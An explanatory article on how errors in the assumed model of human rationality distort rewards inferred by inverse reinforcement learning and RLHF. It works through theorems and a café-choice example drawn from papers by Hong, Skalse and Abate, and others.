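# How sensitive reward inference is to a wrong model of human rationality

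## How are rewards inferred from behaviour, and where does the model of the human come in?

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from what the person does. The estimate takes the form of a reward function, a rule that represents the person's wants by giving a number to each step of behaviour. When the evidence is a series of actions in some environment, researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. IRL is closely related to revealed preference in economics. People also do something similar whenever they guess at each other's goals, which Baker and colleagues (2009) described as running a model of rational planning backwards.

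Engineers infer rewards from behaviour because for many complex tasks nobody can write down a reward that reliably produces the behaviour they want. Developers of language models have the same problem, so they ask people which of two answers is better and fit a reward to the replies, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). All such inference requires a human model, which is an assumed rule for how a person's wants turn into actions. In practice, this model is always at least a little wrong.

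### A decision in numbers

A woman leaving work stops at a street corner, where she can turn left towards a café or go straight home. The *states* are the situations she can be in: at the corner, in the café, outside its locked door, or at home. Her *actions* are the things she can do in each state. The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. Here, turning left leads to an open café with probability 0.8 and to a locked door with probability 0.2. Her reward function gives −0.6 to the detour, 5 to a coffee, 0 to a locked door and 1 to going straight home. The *discount factor* γ, here 0.9, is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

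The value of an action, or Q-value, is the reward of the step itself plus the discounted value of what follows, provided that she goes on to choose well. If the evening ends with the coffee, the locked door or the sofa, the sums are short:

Q(café) = −0.6 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0) = 3

Q(home) = 1

A *policy* is the set of probabilities with which someone takes each action in each state. A flawless chooser with these values would have a policy of going to the café every evening. Real people are less consistent, and a model of the human has to allow for that.

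### The Boltzmann-rational model

The usual allowance is the Boltzmann-rational model, under which better actions are more likely and no action is ever ruled out. In state s, the probability of action a is

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b open to the person. The number β, the rationality coefficient, sets how reliably the better option wins. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows towards infinity all the probability moves to the best action. With β = 1 the woman at the corner turns left with probability exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(1)), which is 88%.

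With two options, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in value)), so only the gap between their values matters. RLHF uses the same formula, with the reward of each answer in place of the Q-value. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, still describe it as the standard model of human choice, usually with β as a fixed constant. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that much earlier work leaves β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

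Two points of terminology can confuse readers who compare the papers. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call β a temperature, although a higher β means less noise. They also distinguish the Boltzmann-rational model from a related one, maximum causal entropy, in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Both have the same exponential form, but in maximum causal entropy the Q-values include the bonus from later steps. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, treat the two models as equivalent. They are equivalent in the street-corner example, where no choices follow the first, but can differ over a long series of choices.

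### Running the model backwards

Suppose an observer knows the streets, how the café operates and the woman's discount factor, but not her rewards. The observer has watched the corner for a hundred evenings and saw her turn left on 88 of them.

*Maximum likelihood* produces a single best estimate. The observer looks for the reward function under which the recorded actions would have been most probable or, in the form that computers handle, the one that minimises

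−(1/n) × Σ log P(aₜ | sₜ, reward)

over the n recorded actions. Here the answer comes out by hand: β × (Q(café) − Q(home)) = ln(88/12), or about 2. If β is 1, the café is worth 2 more than home. An observer who had set β to 0.5 would read a gap of 4 from the same hundred evenings. The two observers agree about which option she prefers and disagree only about the scale. The same holds for the reward function as a whole: double all of her rewards, halve β, and every probability in her policy stays where it was.

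*Bayesian inference* keeps a whole distribution over reward functions. The observer starts with a prior, the probability of each candidate before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions under that candidate:

P(reward | actions) ∝ P(reward) × Π P(aₜ | sₜ, reward).

Suppose the café is worth either 2 more than home or 2 less, and both are equally likely at the start. With β = 1, one left turn raises the probability that it is worth more to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. After a single left turn, by contrast, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the largest gap the observer is willing to consider, because a bigger gap always makes that turn more probable.

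Hong and colleagues study maximum likelihood, arguing that it copes better with large problems. Ghosal and colleagues use Bayesian inference, which they can compute exactly in small grid worlds by limiting the reward to 1,000 possible values. The human model enters both methods through the term P(a | s, reward), so everything the observer concludes about what the woman wants depends on that term.

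### What can be wrong with the model

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a person who turns rewards into a policy by a rule g and an observer who assumes the rule is f. The human model is misspecified if f and g differ. If the person's true reward is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and infers a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R).

Under that equation, a wrong model can fit the data perfectly. The observer with β at 0.5 predicts the 88% exactly as well as the observer with β at 1, and watching the corner for more evenings would not show which of them is mistaken. Skalse and Abate's definition of misspecification includes errors like this, which the data cannot reveal. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, uses the word more narrowly, for a model that cannot match the true distribution under any setting of its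 parameters.

The observer can get the discount factor wrong as well as the noise level. If the observer assumes γ is 0.5 when the woman's is 0.9, and has the other rewards right, then a coffee must be worth 9 to explain her behaviour, when it is actually worth 5. The form of discounting may also be wrong. Standard models shrink a reward by the same factor at each step, but a large body of behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving immediate rewards disproportionate weight, so that a plan that looked best last week can lose out when it is time to act.

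People also act on false beliefs about their environment. If the woman thinks the café never closes early, a coffee worth only 4 to her produces the same 88%, and an observer who assumes she knows the correct odds will still infer a value of 5. Hong and colleagues mention a more practical case in which a person steers a robot arm clumsily because the controls are unfamiliar, and the robot infers the wrong goal.

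People also have systematic biases, such as optimism or feeling a loss more keenly than an equal gain. Random slips average out over many observations, but a bias pushes choices the same way every time, so more data makes the observer surer of the wrong answer. Horter and colleagues therefore object to a fixed β, which treats every departure from the better option as uniform noise.

The observer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in a flashy packet and buys them. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheap ones concludes that she likes flashy packaging.

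If an observer tries to learn both the reward and the model of the human from the same behaviour, and favours simple explanations, the learning problem always admits degenerate solutions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in 2018, as Skalse and Abate recount.

### An early statement of the worry

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (republished by the AI Alignment Forum in November 2018), Steinhardt and Evans argue that a learning algorithm can predict a person's actions well and still get their values wrong. This can happen because the values are never observed directly and the algorithm only has to predict actions. They were interested in the problem because of proposals to have powerful AI systems learn human values through IRL.

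In one of their examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that people know everything relevant infers that this person wanted a walk.

In a second example, which Steinhardt and Evans simulated, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. They first applied Bayesian inference to her choices using a model that treated her as rational apart from an unknown amount of noise. After six days of waiting, the model gave a very high probability that she did not care about the task. When she finally did the work, that probability returned to roughly its starting value, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as a lot of noise. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never gave a high probability that she didn't care. Although the first model estimated the noise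 level from the data, it had no way to represent procrastination.

The third example shows why checking predictions may not help. A person does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who concludes that the person enjoys boring work will predict their behaviour correctly on 99% of the days. Another observer who understands the goal but gets a small detail of the plan wrong may well score lower. Choosing the model that predicts best would then lead to the wrong reward.

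These cases are constructed, and Alice is one simulated person. They show that a plausible model of the human can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward, but they don't show how common this is or how large the modelling error has to be.

### Ambiguity that remains when the model is right

A separate problem, often confused with this one, is that several reward functions may fit the same behaviour even when the observer has exactly the right human model and unlimited data. Adding 10 to the value of both the café and home does not change the woman's policy, because the Boltzmann-rational formula depends only on differences in value. Ng and Russell found the same problem for perfectly rational behaviour and called it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that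 a noisy chooser's behaviour determines the reward only up to an arbitrary choice of value function, which is the value the person attaches to being in each state.

Researchers call a reward identifiable if perfect data and a correct human model would single it out. When a reward is not identifiable, the observer is left with a set of candidates that includes the true one, whereas a misspecified human model can lead the observer to infer a single false reward with confidence. Watching the person in a second environment can shrink the set of candidates, but it does not remove the error if the observer interprets the new behaviour with the same faulty model.

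Several rewards can fit the same behaviour equally well. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, because they regard identifiability as a separate subject. Skalse and Abate allow for more than one. They require only that the observer infer a reward equivalent to the true one for the purpose at hand, and they consider only human models that would achieve this if the models were correct.

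### What "nearly right" could mean

Nobody expects a perfect model of the human, so Hong and colleagues, Skalse and Abate, and Ghosal and colleagues all ask whether a nearly correct model yields a nearly correct reward. If it does, each improvement to the model makes the inferred reward more accurate. If it doesn't, reward inference may fail however much psychology goes into the model. The three groups differ in how they measure both the error in the model and the error in the reward.

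Hong and colleagues measure error in the human model with the KL divergence, which is a measure in nats of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the woman turns left 88% of the time and the model, given her true rewards, predicts 73% (as it does with β = 0.5), the divergence is about 0.07 nats. They compute it both as the worst case over all states and all possible rewards, and as an average over the states the person actually visits, under the true reward. Skalse and Abate mostly study which *kinds* of error are tolerable, whatever their size. Ghosal and colleagues focus on the gap between the assumed β and the β that fits the person best.

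The papers differ more in how they measure reward error. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between the parameters of the inferred reward and those of the true one. They would have preferred to measure performance, but an inferred reward is meant for use in new environments, and some environment will always magnify a small disagreement between the two rewards. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be small when the rewards differ in important ways, and large when they don't. Their 2022 paper checks whether the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, the same policy ordering, which is the ranking of all policies from best to worst. Their 2024 paper adds a distance tied to worst-case regret, the largest amount of true reward that someone could lose by acting on the inferred reward. Ghosal and colleagues measure regret directly, in the environments they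 test.

In the example of the woman at the corner, an observer who wrongly sets β to 0.5 infers a reward gap of 4 when the true gap is 2, a numerical error of 100%. Judged by policy ordering, the observer has made no error, because the inferred reward still ranks the café above home, and choosing for her on that basis loses nothing. A tiny numerical error can also reverse the ordering. Rewards of 0.01 for the café and −0.01 for home are very close to the same pair with the signs swapped, but the two pairs lead to opposite choices.

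## Does a small error in the human model cause only a small error in the inferred reward?

Hong and colleagues proved that an arbitrarily small error in the human model can make the inferred reward as wrong as it could possibly be. They also proved that, under an additional assumption about the model, the reward error is at most a constant times the model error. How reassuring this bound is depends on how often the assumption holds and how large the constant is.

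Both theorems measure the reward error as the squared distance between reward parameters, but they measure the model error differently. The first uses the worst-case KL divergence and shows that the estimate can fail even when that divergence is tiny. The second requires only the average divergence at the true reward to be small.

### A tiny error that ruins the estimate

The simplest example of the first theorem has only one observed action. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the choice depends on one reward parameter that also lies between 0 and 1. Under the assumed model, people with a low parameter mostly pick low numbers and people with a high parameter mostly pick high ones. The person picks 0.99, so the observer infers a parameter near 1.

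Now suppose real people follow the model except in a very narrow interval around 0.99. People with a high parameter never pick a number in that interval, while people with a parameter near 0 very occasionally do. The same action is then evidence of a parameter near 0, and the observer's estimate is off by almost the whole range.

The KL divergence is small. If the model gives the interval a probability of 0.001, removing that probability and spreading it over the other numbers produces a divergence of −ln(1 − 0.001), or about 0.001 nats. A narrower interval makes the divergence smaller. The same construction works for a longer record of behaviour, with a tiny interval around each observed action.

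Hong and colleagues call such biases adversarial and think real people are unlikely to have them. The biases would have to occur exactly at the recorded actions, but people have their biases before anyone records their behaviour. The example also relies on a very unlikely observation, since a person with a parameter near 0 would almost never pick 0.99. And the construction needs actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles, because a choice between two buttons has no narrow interval to which the change could be confined. So the theorem rules out any guarantee based on KL divergence alone, but it gives little indication of how often reward inference fails.

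Other researchers sometimes cite only the negative result. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for example, lists it as evidence that reward inference can be "highly brittle". Hong and colleagues describe their positive result as arguably more important.

### When small errors stay small

The positive result assumes that the human model is *strongly log-concave*. A model is log-concave if the logarithm of the probability it gives an observed action, plotted against the reward parameter, is a curve that never bends upwards. It is strongly log-concave, with constant c, if the curve bends downwards by at least c everywhere, so that it falls away from its peak at least as fast as (c/2) × distance². The smaller c is, the more a reward can differ from the best one and still explain the behaviour almost equally well.

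Under this assumption, the theorem states that

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The proof is short if the observer has unlimited data. Write θ* for the true reward parameters, θ′ for the inferred ones, and L(θ) for the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's actions when the parameters are θ. Maximum likelihood picks the θ′ at which L is highest. Since L is an average of strongly concave curves, it is strongly concave too, and so

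(c/2) × ‖θ′ − θ*‖² ≤ L(θ′) − L(θ*).

By Gibbs' inequality, no model can give a person's actions a higher average log-probability than the person's own policy does. Replacing L(θ′) with the average log-probability under that policy therefore makes the right-hand side larger or leaves it the same. The right-hand side is then the average log-probability under the person's own policy minus the average under the model at the true reward, which is the definition of the KL divergence. Multiplying both sides by 2/c gives the bound.

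Only the assumed model has to be log-concave. The person's real policy can have any shape, including one with gaps around particular actions, because unlimited data contain unusual observations only as often as the person produces them. With a limited sample, random sampling adds error even if the model is perfect.

The bound on the squared distance is proportional to the divergence, so the bound on the distance shrinks more slowly than the divergence does. Dividing the divergence by 100 divides the bound on the distance by only 10.

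### How large the constant can be

A choice between two options illustrates how much c matters. Let β be 1, and suppose the observer knows the better option is worth 0 to 5 more than the other. The curvature of the log-probability is p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the better choice. It is 0.25 when the options are equally good, but only 0.0066 at a difference of 5, where the model predicts 99.3% correct choices. The theorem requires one value of c for the whole range, so c is 0.0066 and 2/c is about 300.

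Suppose the true difference is 5 and the person chooses correctly 98% of the time, perhaps because their finger occasionally slips. The divergence from the model is only 0.0087 nats, but the observer infers a difference of ln(98/2), or 3.89, a squared error of 1.23. The bound is 2.6, only about twice the actual squared error.

If the true difference is 1, the same divergence causes a much smaller error in the inferred reward. The model predicts 73% correct choices, and a person who chooses correctly 67% of the time is again about 0.0087 nats away from it. The observer infers a difference of 0.71, an error of about 0.29, or 0.08 when squared. So the same model error produces a squared reward error fifteen times as large when the preference is strong.

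A wider range of possible rewards makes the guarantee weaker. If the reward difference can be as large as 10, then 2/c is about 44,000, and if it has no upper limit, there is no positive c. The problem is not only that the proof is loose, because someone who presses the wrong button 2% of the time regardless of the stakes will never appear to have a preference stronger than 3.89, however strong it really is.

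Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, found a related effect in the Bradley–Terry model, the two-option formula that developers use in RLHF. A small change in one predicted preference can greatly change another. In their example, the data show people preferring A to C 99% of the time and C to B 2% of the time. Two trained models both learn the 2% figure exactly, but one learns 98.01% for A over C and the other learns 99.99%. The first model then predicts that people are indifferent between A and B, while the second predicts that they almost always prefer A. (The paper gives 96% for the second model's prediction, but its formula yields 99.5%.) Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity appears whenever preferences are nearly unanimous, and that it affects a broad class of pairwise models.

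### When the assumption fails

A strongly concave curve has only one peak, so strong log-concavity implies that a single reward fits the data best. An unrestricted reward function fails this condition because adding the same amount to every option changes no choices, so the log-probability is flat in that direction and c is zero. The theorem can apply only if the observer has ruled such changes out, for example by fixing the value of going home at 1.

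Planning ahead can also break the assumption. Suppose that a left turn leads to a square with a café worth θ and a bakery worth 2, and that the woman will go to whichever she likes better. When θ is below 2, she would choose the bakery, so the probability of a left turn does not depend on θ. Above 2, it rises with θ. A curve that is flat and then rises is not concave, and an observer who sees her turn left cannot tell a café worth nothing from one worth 2. Hong and colleagues give another counterexample, which shows that log-concavity can fail even in a 3×3 grid world.

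The main criticism of the theorem rests on these gaps. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward. They call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition" that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined, and they reject squared distance as a measure of reward error. They note that Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and explicitly leave open whether strong log-concavity typically holds.

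The theorem is correct, but the objections limit where it applies. In the two-option example, we can calculate c and see how strong the guarantee is. When the reward has many parameters and the person plans many steps ahead, we can't assume in advance that c is above zero.

### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues apply the theorem to false beliefs about the transition dynamics and to short-sightedness, where the human's discount factor is smaller than the model assumes. Two corollaries bound the error in the inferred reward in terms of the size of the bias.

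If a person is Boltzmann-rational and a bias changes each Q-value by at most δ, then it changes each log-probability by at most 2βδ. The KL divergence is therefore at most 2βδ, and the squared reward error is at most 4βδ/c. A slightly wrong belief or discount factor gives a small δ, as long as the person does not look too far ahead.

That proviso matters when the model gets a person's short-sightedness wrong. If rewards are at most 1 per step in size, using a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.90 can change a Q-value by at most 0.91. Using 0.98 instead of 0.99 can change it by as much as 50, because a person with a discount factor of 0.99 cares about rewards a hundred steps away. Skalse and Abate, who place no such restriction on the reward function, are much more pessimistic about wrong discount factors.

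A randomised trial provides direct evidence that people act on false beliefs when they teach machines. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) had 211 people give feedback on navigation in a grid world. They taught the participants how the world worked, then used written instructions to change that understanding. The participants' beliefs about the dynamics influenced their feedback, whether they were comparing two routes, correcting a route or deciding when to switch the agent off. The trial measured changes in feedback, so it confirms the bias but does not show how large an error it causes in the inferred reward.

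### A more realistic model can give a worse answer

The theorem guarantees that a more accurate model of human psychology will lead to better reward estimates only if the changes to the model reduce the total divergence at the true reward. Correcting a single mistake may increase that divergence.

The woman wrongly believes that the café never closes early. An observer who doesn't know about her mistake infers that a coffee is worth 5 to her, when it is worth 4. A second observer doesn't know about it either, but also sets β too high, at 1.56 instead of 1. The second observer's two errors cancel, giving an estimate of exactly 4. If this observer corrects only β, the estimate gets worse, rising to 5.

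The theorem allows for this. Before the correction, the second observer's model, given the true reward, predicts that she turns left 88% of the time, which matches her behavior exactly, so the divergence is zero. Afterwards it predicts 78%, and the divergence is about 0.03 nats. But the observer can't calculate either divergence without knowing the true reward, which is what the observer is trying to infer. In practice, researchers can measure this divergence only in tasks where they already know what the person wants.

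### The experiments

Hong and colleagues tested their conclusions in settings where they knew the true reward. The first were three grid worlds of 8×4 squares, in which 30% of moves slipped in an unintended direction. The reward had one unknown parameter, which the algorithm estimated from 10,000 observations of a simulated person, searching values between 1 and 4.

They then moved to Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft safely, and again began with simulated people. Calculating a KL divergence requires the probability of each choice a person could make, which nobody can observe directly. So for a more realistic test, they trained a policy to imitate 10 human players and treated it as the true human policy.

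The results agreed with the stability theorem. The inferred reward came closer to the true one as the human model came closer to the policy that produced the behaviour, and the sudden failures described in the instability theorem did not appear.

This is encouraging, but the tests were easy. They had only one unknown parameter, which left few ways for a wrong model to make one motive look like another. In the grid worlds, the search range also capped the squared error at 9. When a reward has dozens of features, the algorithm can mistake a bias for a preference in many more ways.

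The way the researchers varied the model error was also favourable. They blended the assumed model with the true policy in different proportions, so each improvement moved the model closer to the truth in every respect at once. The experiments do not test piecemeal improvements, which are more typical of real progress in modelling people. For example, a researcher may add hyperbolic discounting but still leave out false beliefs. The coffee example shows that such a partial correction can make the estimate worse.

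### Newer bounds

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends these results, mostly through theory. In the closest successor, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues study how to choose the environments in which to watch a person so that the inferred reward also works in other environments. They measure error by performance under the true reward.

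Villin and colleagues replace the single constant c with a curvature calculated separately for each environment and each direction in which the reward could change. Their method leaves directions with no curvature out of the estimate, because the environment gives no information about them. This answers part of Skalse and Abate's objection, since the method no longer requires a unique best-fitting reward.

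An appendix to the paper covers a person who is noisier or more consistent than the model assumes. This mismatch rescales the inferred reward, as a wrong β does at the street corner. The learned policy keeps the assumed noise level, so with a rescaled reward it behaves too randomly or not randomly enough. More demonstrations do not remove the resulting loss. The loss grows at most with the square of the mismatch, so the limit for a 20% error is four times the limit for a 10% error.

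However, the guarantee covers only people whose behaviour matches the assumed model exactly for some slightly different reward, which must be the same in every environment. People with false beliefs will often fall outside it, because the same belief can look like different preferences in different environments. With the settings that Villin and colleagues use in their experiments, which include episodes of 100 steps, the permitted distance between the two rewards is about 0.000005, while the true reward can have a length of up to 1. Like c, this is a worst-case requirement, and the method may tolerate much larger distances in practice.

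Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a learner that cannot see the true state, such as a chatbot that has to guess what its user believes or intends. The learner guesses the state using an imperfect model of how the state changes, then infers a reward from the user's comparisons. In their bound, the error from having few comparisons shrinks as more are collected, but the error from the imperfect model does not.

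In this setting, each wrong guess feeds into the next, so errors can build up. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the errors stay bounded if the influence of the past fades quickly enough. If the observations from any two hidden states overlap by half, then the same action taken in any two states must lead to next-state probabilities that overlap by more than 60%. This condition is demanding, and a user's goals may well persist for longer than it allows.

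People giving feedback can also be wrong about what the agent in training can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that people judge an agent's behaviour partly by what they think it can do. Someone may reject a risky shortcut because they expect the agent to fail at it, but under a standard model this would count as dislike of the shortcut itself. Dandekar and colleagues bound the error of the final policy by the gap between the person's beliefs and an ideal set of beliefs. Their result suggests correcting the person's beliefs before asking for feedback, a remedy that a bound on the human model alone does not suggest.

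## Which errors leave the inferred preferences intact, and which do not?

A bound based on KL divergence is the same for all modelling errors of the same size, but some very large errors do no harm. Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which departures from the assumed human model still let an observer infer the right preferences.

The observer has unlimited data but an incorrect model of the person. They know the exact probability of each action in each state, and look for a reward function under which the assumed model produces those probabilities. The reward can be any function of the state, the action and the next state. If several functions fit, the observer may pick any of them. An error in the model counts as harmless only if the observer succeeds whichever function they pick and whatever the person's true reward is.

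The observer has to recover either the best policies or the full ordering of policies. Knowing the best policies is enough for someone who can always carry out one of them, but choosing sensibly between two imperfect policies requires the full ordering.

### What each human model tolerates

An observer who assumes the Boltzmann-rational model recovers the best policies if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the optimal actions most often. Any pattern of probabilities that meets these two conditions will do. Suppose the woman at the corner can choose between a café worth 3, a bakery worth 2 and going home, worth 1. She picks the café 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. An observer with β = 1 correctly ranks the café first but wrongly infers that it is worth ln 8, or about 2.1, more than either alternative.

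The inferred ordering is wrong, because the observer now thinks the bakery and home are equally good. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann-rational model recovers the full ordering only if the sole error is in β. The same β must also apply to all of the person's decisions. If she is careful about large decisions and careless about small ones, the observer mistakes the extra care for a stronger preference.

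Both conditions must hold for every reward the person might have, which rules out most systematic biases. Slight loss aversion, for example, changes the most likely action only when a decision is close, but some possible rewards will always make it close. The observer can therefore recover the best policies despite many kinds of random error, but is not guaranteed to recover them if the person has even a weak bias.

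An observer who assumes perfect choice will infer the wrong preferences if that assumption is wrong in any way. Under that model, every action the person ever takes must be optimal, so if the woman goes home one evening in a hundred, the observer concludes that she likes home and the café equally. A perfect chooser's behaviour shows only which actions are best, so any error about that behaviour is also an error about preferences. Boltzmann-rational behaviour also contains exact probabilities, and many errors affect only those probabilities.

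In the maximum-causal-entropy model, the bonus for acting randomly depends on entropy, and the person maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ × (reward at step t + α × entropy of the choice at step t).

Entropy measures how random a choice is. It is zero when the person is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The weight α sets how much randomness is worth. Skalse and Abate illustrate the idea with a traveller who chooses a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several changes, because the faster route works only if nothing goes wrong. An observer who uses this model recovers the full ordering even if α is wrong, but not if anything else in the model is wrong.

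Confusing the maximum-causal-entropy model with the Boltzmann-rational one can reverse the inferred preferences. Suppose the woman can go home, which is worth 1, or walk to a square with four shops worth 0.5 each. With γ = 0.9, walking to the square is worth only 0.45, so home is better. But if she follows the maximum-causal-entropy model with α = 1, having four equal shops to choose from adds ln 4 to the value of being in the square. Walking there is then worth 0.9 × 1.89 = 1.70, and she does it 67% of the time. An observer who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 infers that each shop is worth 1.89 and that she should always go to the square.

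### Measuring the distance between two sets of preferences

All three models fail the 2022 tests if the discount factor or the transition dynamics are wrong by any amount. Those tests are all-or-nothing, though, and Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to a similar ordering. To check this, they needed a way to measure how much two orderings differ.

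Squared distance does not serve this purpose, because it depends on the scale of a reward and the ordering does not. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate use a STARC distance (short for "standardised reward comparison") instead. The calculation has three steps:

1. Strip out the parts of each reward that cannot affect any choice, by replacing it with the smallest reward that gives every policy the same advantage over every other.
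2. Divide the result by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. At a corner with only two options, an observer who reverses the woman's preference infers a reward at distance 1 from hers, and one who wrongly thinks she is indifferent infers a reward at distance 0.5.

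The main argument for STARC is its link to regret. If the STARC distance is small, switching from one policy to another that the inferred reward ranks at least as high can lose only a small share of the true reward at stake, whereas if the distance is large, some such switch loses a large share. Skalse and Abate prove that any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. They acknowledge that this notion of regret is strict, since it covers every pair of policies, including ones nobody would consider.

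### Almost equal behaviour, opposite preferences

Suppose the café is worth 0.01 more to the woman than home. With β = 1, she turns left 50.25% of the time. If the café were worth 0.01 less than home, she would turn left 49.75% of the time. An observer would need about 160,000 evenings before the difference from a coin toss reached two standard errors. A bias that shifts her behaviour by half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference, which makes the STARC distance 1.

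Skalse and Abate prove that small changes in behaviour are safe only if very different rewards always produce clearly different policies. No continuous human model meets this condition when every reward is possible. A model is continuous if a small enough change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy. The Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models are both continuous, so neither can guarantee a STARC error below 1, however small the change in behaviour.

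They concede that the example is not very worrying by itself, because few people have such weak preferences about everything. But requiring a minimum reward size does not rule out such preferences. Rewards of 10.005 for the café and 9.995 for home are both large, but they differ so little that the woman still barely cares which she gets.

It would help to know that the part of the reward that affects choices is neither very weak nor very strong. Preferences that differ clearly would then always produce Boltzmann-rational policies at least some minimum distance apart, so a small enough change in behaviour would do little harm to the inferred preferences. The upper limit matters because very strong preferences all lead to nearly perfect choices, which look alike.

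### A loan hidden in the reward

Errors in the discount factor cause a different problem, which does not depend on faint preferences. It comes from *potential shaping*, a way of changing a reward without changing anyone's choices. Give each state a number Φ, its potential, and add

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward of each step. Over a whole series of steps, the discounted additions cancel out except for −Φ(first state), which is the same whatever the person does.

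Suppose Φ is 1 at one state and 0 everywhere else, and we add 1,000 × [0.99 × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)] to the reward. Entering the state now adds 990, and leaving it subtracts 1,000. If a person with a discount factor of 0.99 enters and leaves on the next step, they value the later loss at exactly 990 when they enter. The two amounts cancel, so the added reward gives them no reason to make or avoid the visit.

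An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 therefore predicts the same behaviour with or without the loan, and may include it in the inferred reward. But suppose the person's discount factor is really 0.98. The discounted repayment is then only 980, so the loan is worth a net 10 each time the person enters the state. A robot that acts on the inferred reward with γ = 0.98 will keep returning to that state, even if the person has no interest in it. A loan in the other direction would make the robot avoid the state.

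Bringing the two discount factors closer together doesn't solve the problem, because a larger loan makes up for a smaller gap. Using the inferred reward with the observer's own γ of 0.99 doesn't solve it either, because the person's true reward may contain a loan that is worth nothing at 0.98, and so never affects their behaviour, but matters at 0.99.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result. If the observer's discount factor differs at all from the person's, no human model that is unaffected by potential shaping can guarantee a STARC error below 0.5. The theorem holds in any environment where actions affect what happens next, and it covers all three standard models. Their 2022 presumption was therefore wrong in the worst case.

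The figure of 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. Two rewards that are almost the full distance of 1 apart can produce the same behaviour, so any reward the observer infers from that behaviour must be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards, which have almost nothing to do with each other. But by their formula, orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is still a large error.

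### Wrong odds

The same threshold applies to errors in the transition dynamics, even if the observer is wrong about only one action in one state. Suppose the observer thinks a left turn leads to an open café with probability 0.8 and to a locked door with probability 0.2. The hidden term subtracts 1,000 from the reward for arriving at the open café and adds 4,000 to the reward for arriving at the locked door. At those odds the changes cancel on average, so the predicted behaviour stays the same. If the café is really open with probability 0.81, the hidden term lowers the expected reward of every left turn by 50, far more than a coffee is worth.

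A large error in the assumed dynamics can distort the inferred preferences even when the rewards are small numbers. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with slippery floors, where a person who tries to move right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes, and a second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the person always moves straight, the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

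More realistic psychology does not necessarily remove these blind spots. Skalse and Abate show that any model that derives behaviour from the optimal Q-values cannot tolerate wrong dynamics, because the Q-values already average over the possible outcomes. This theorem might not apply to a model with risk aversion, since a person who dislikes risk would not ignore a gamble with thousands at stake.

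### Why the linear bound is also true

The street corner example shows how Hong and colleagues' linear bound on the damage from a wrong discount factor and Skalse and Abate's result can both be correct, even though they seem to contradict each other.

Suppose the woman's discount factor is 0.9, the observer assumes 0.89, and the only unknown is the value of a coffee. The observer solves −0.6 + 0.89 × 0.8 × coffee = 3 and gets 5.06 instead of 5, so the small error in the discount factor causes a small error in the inferred reward.

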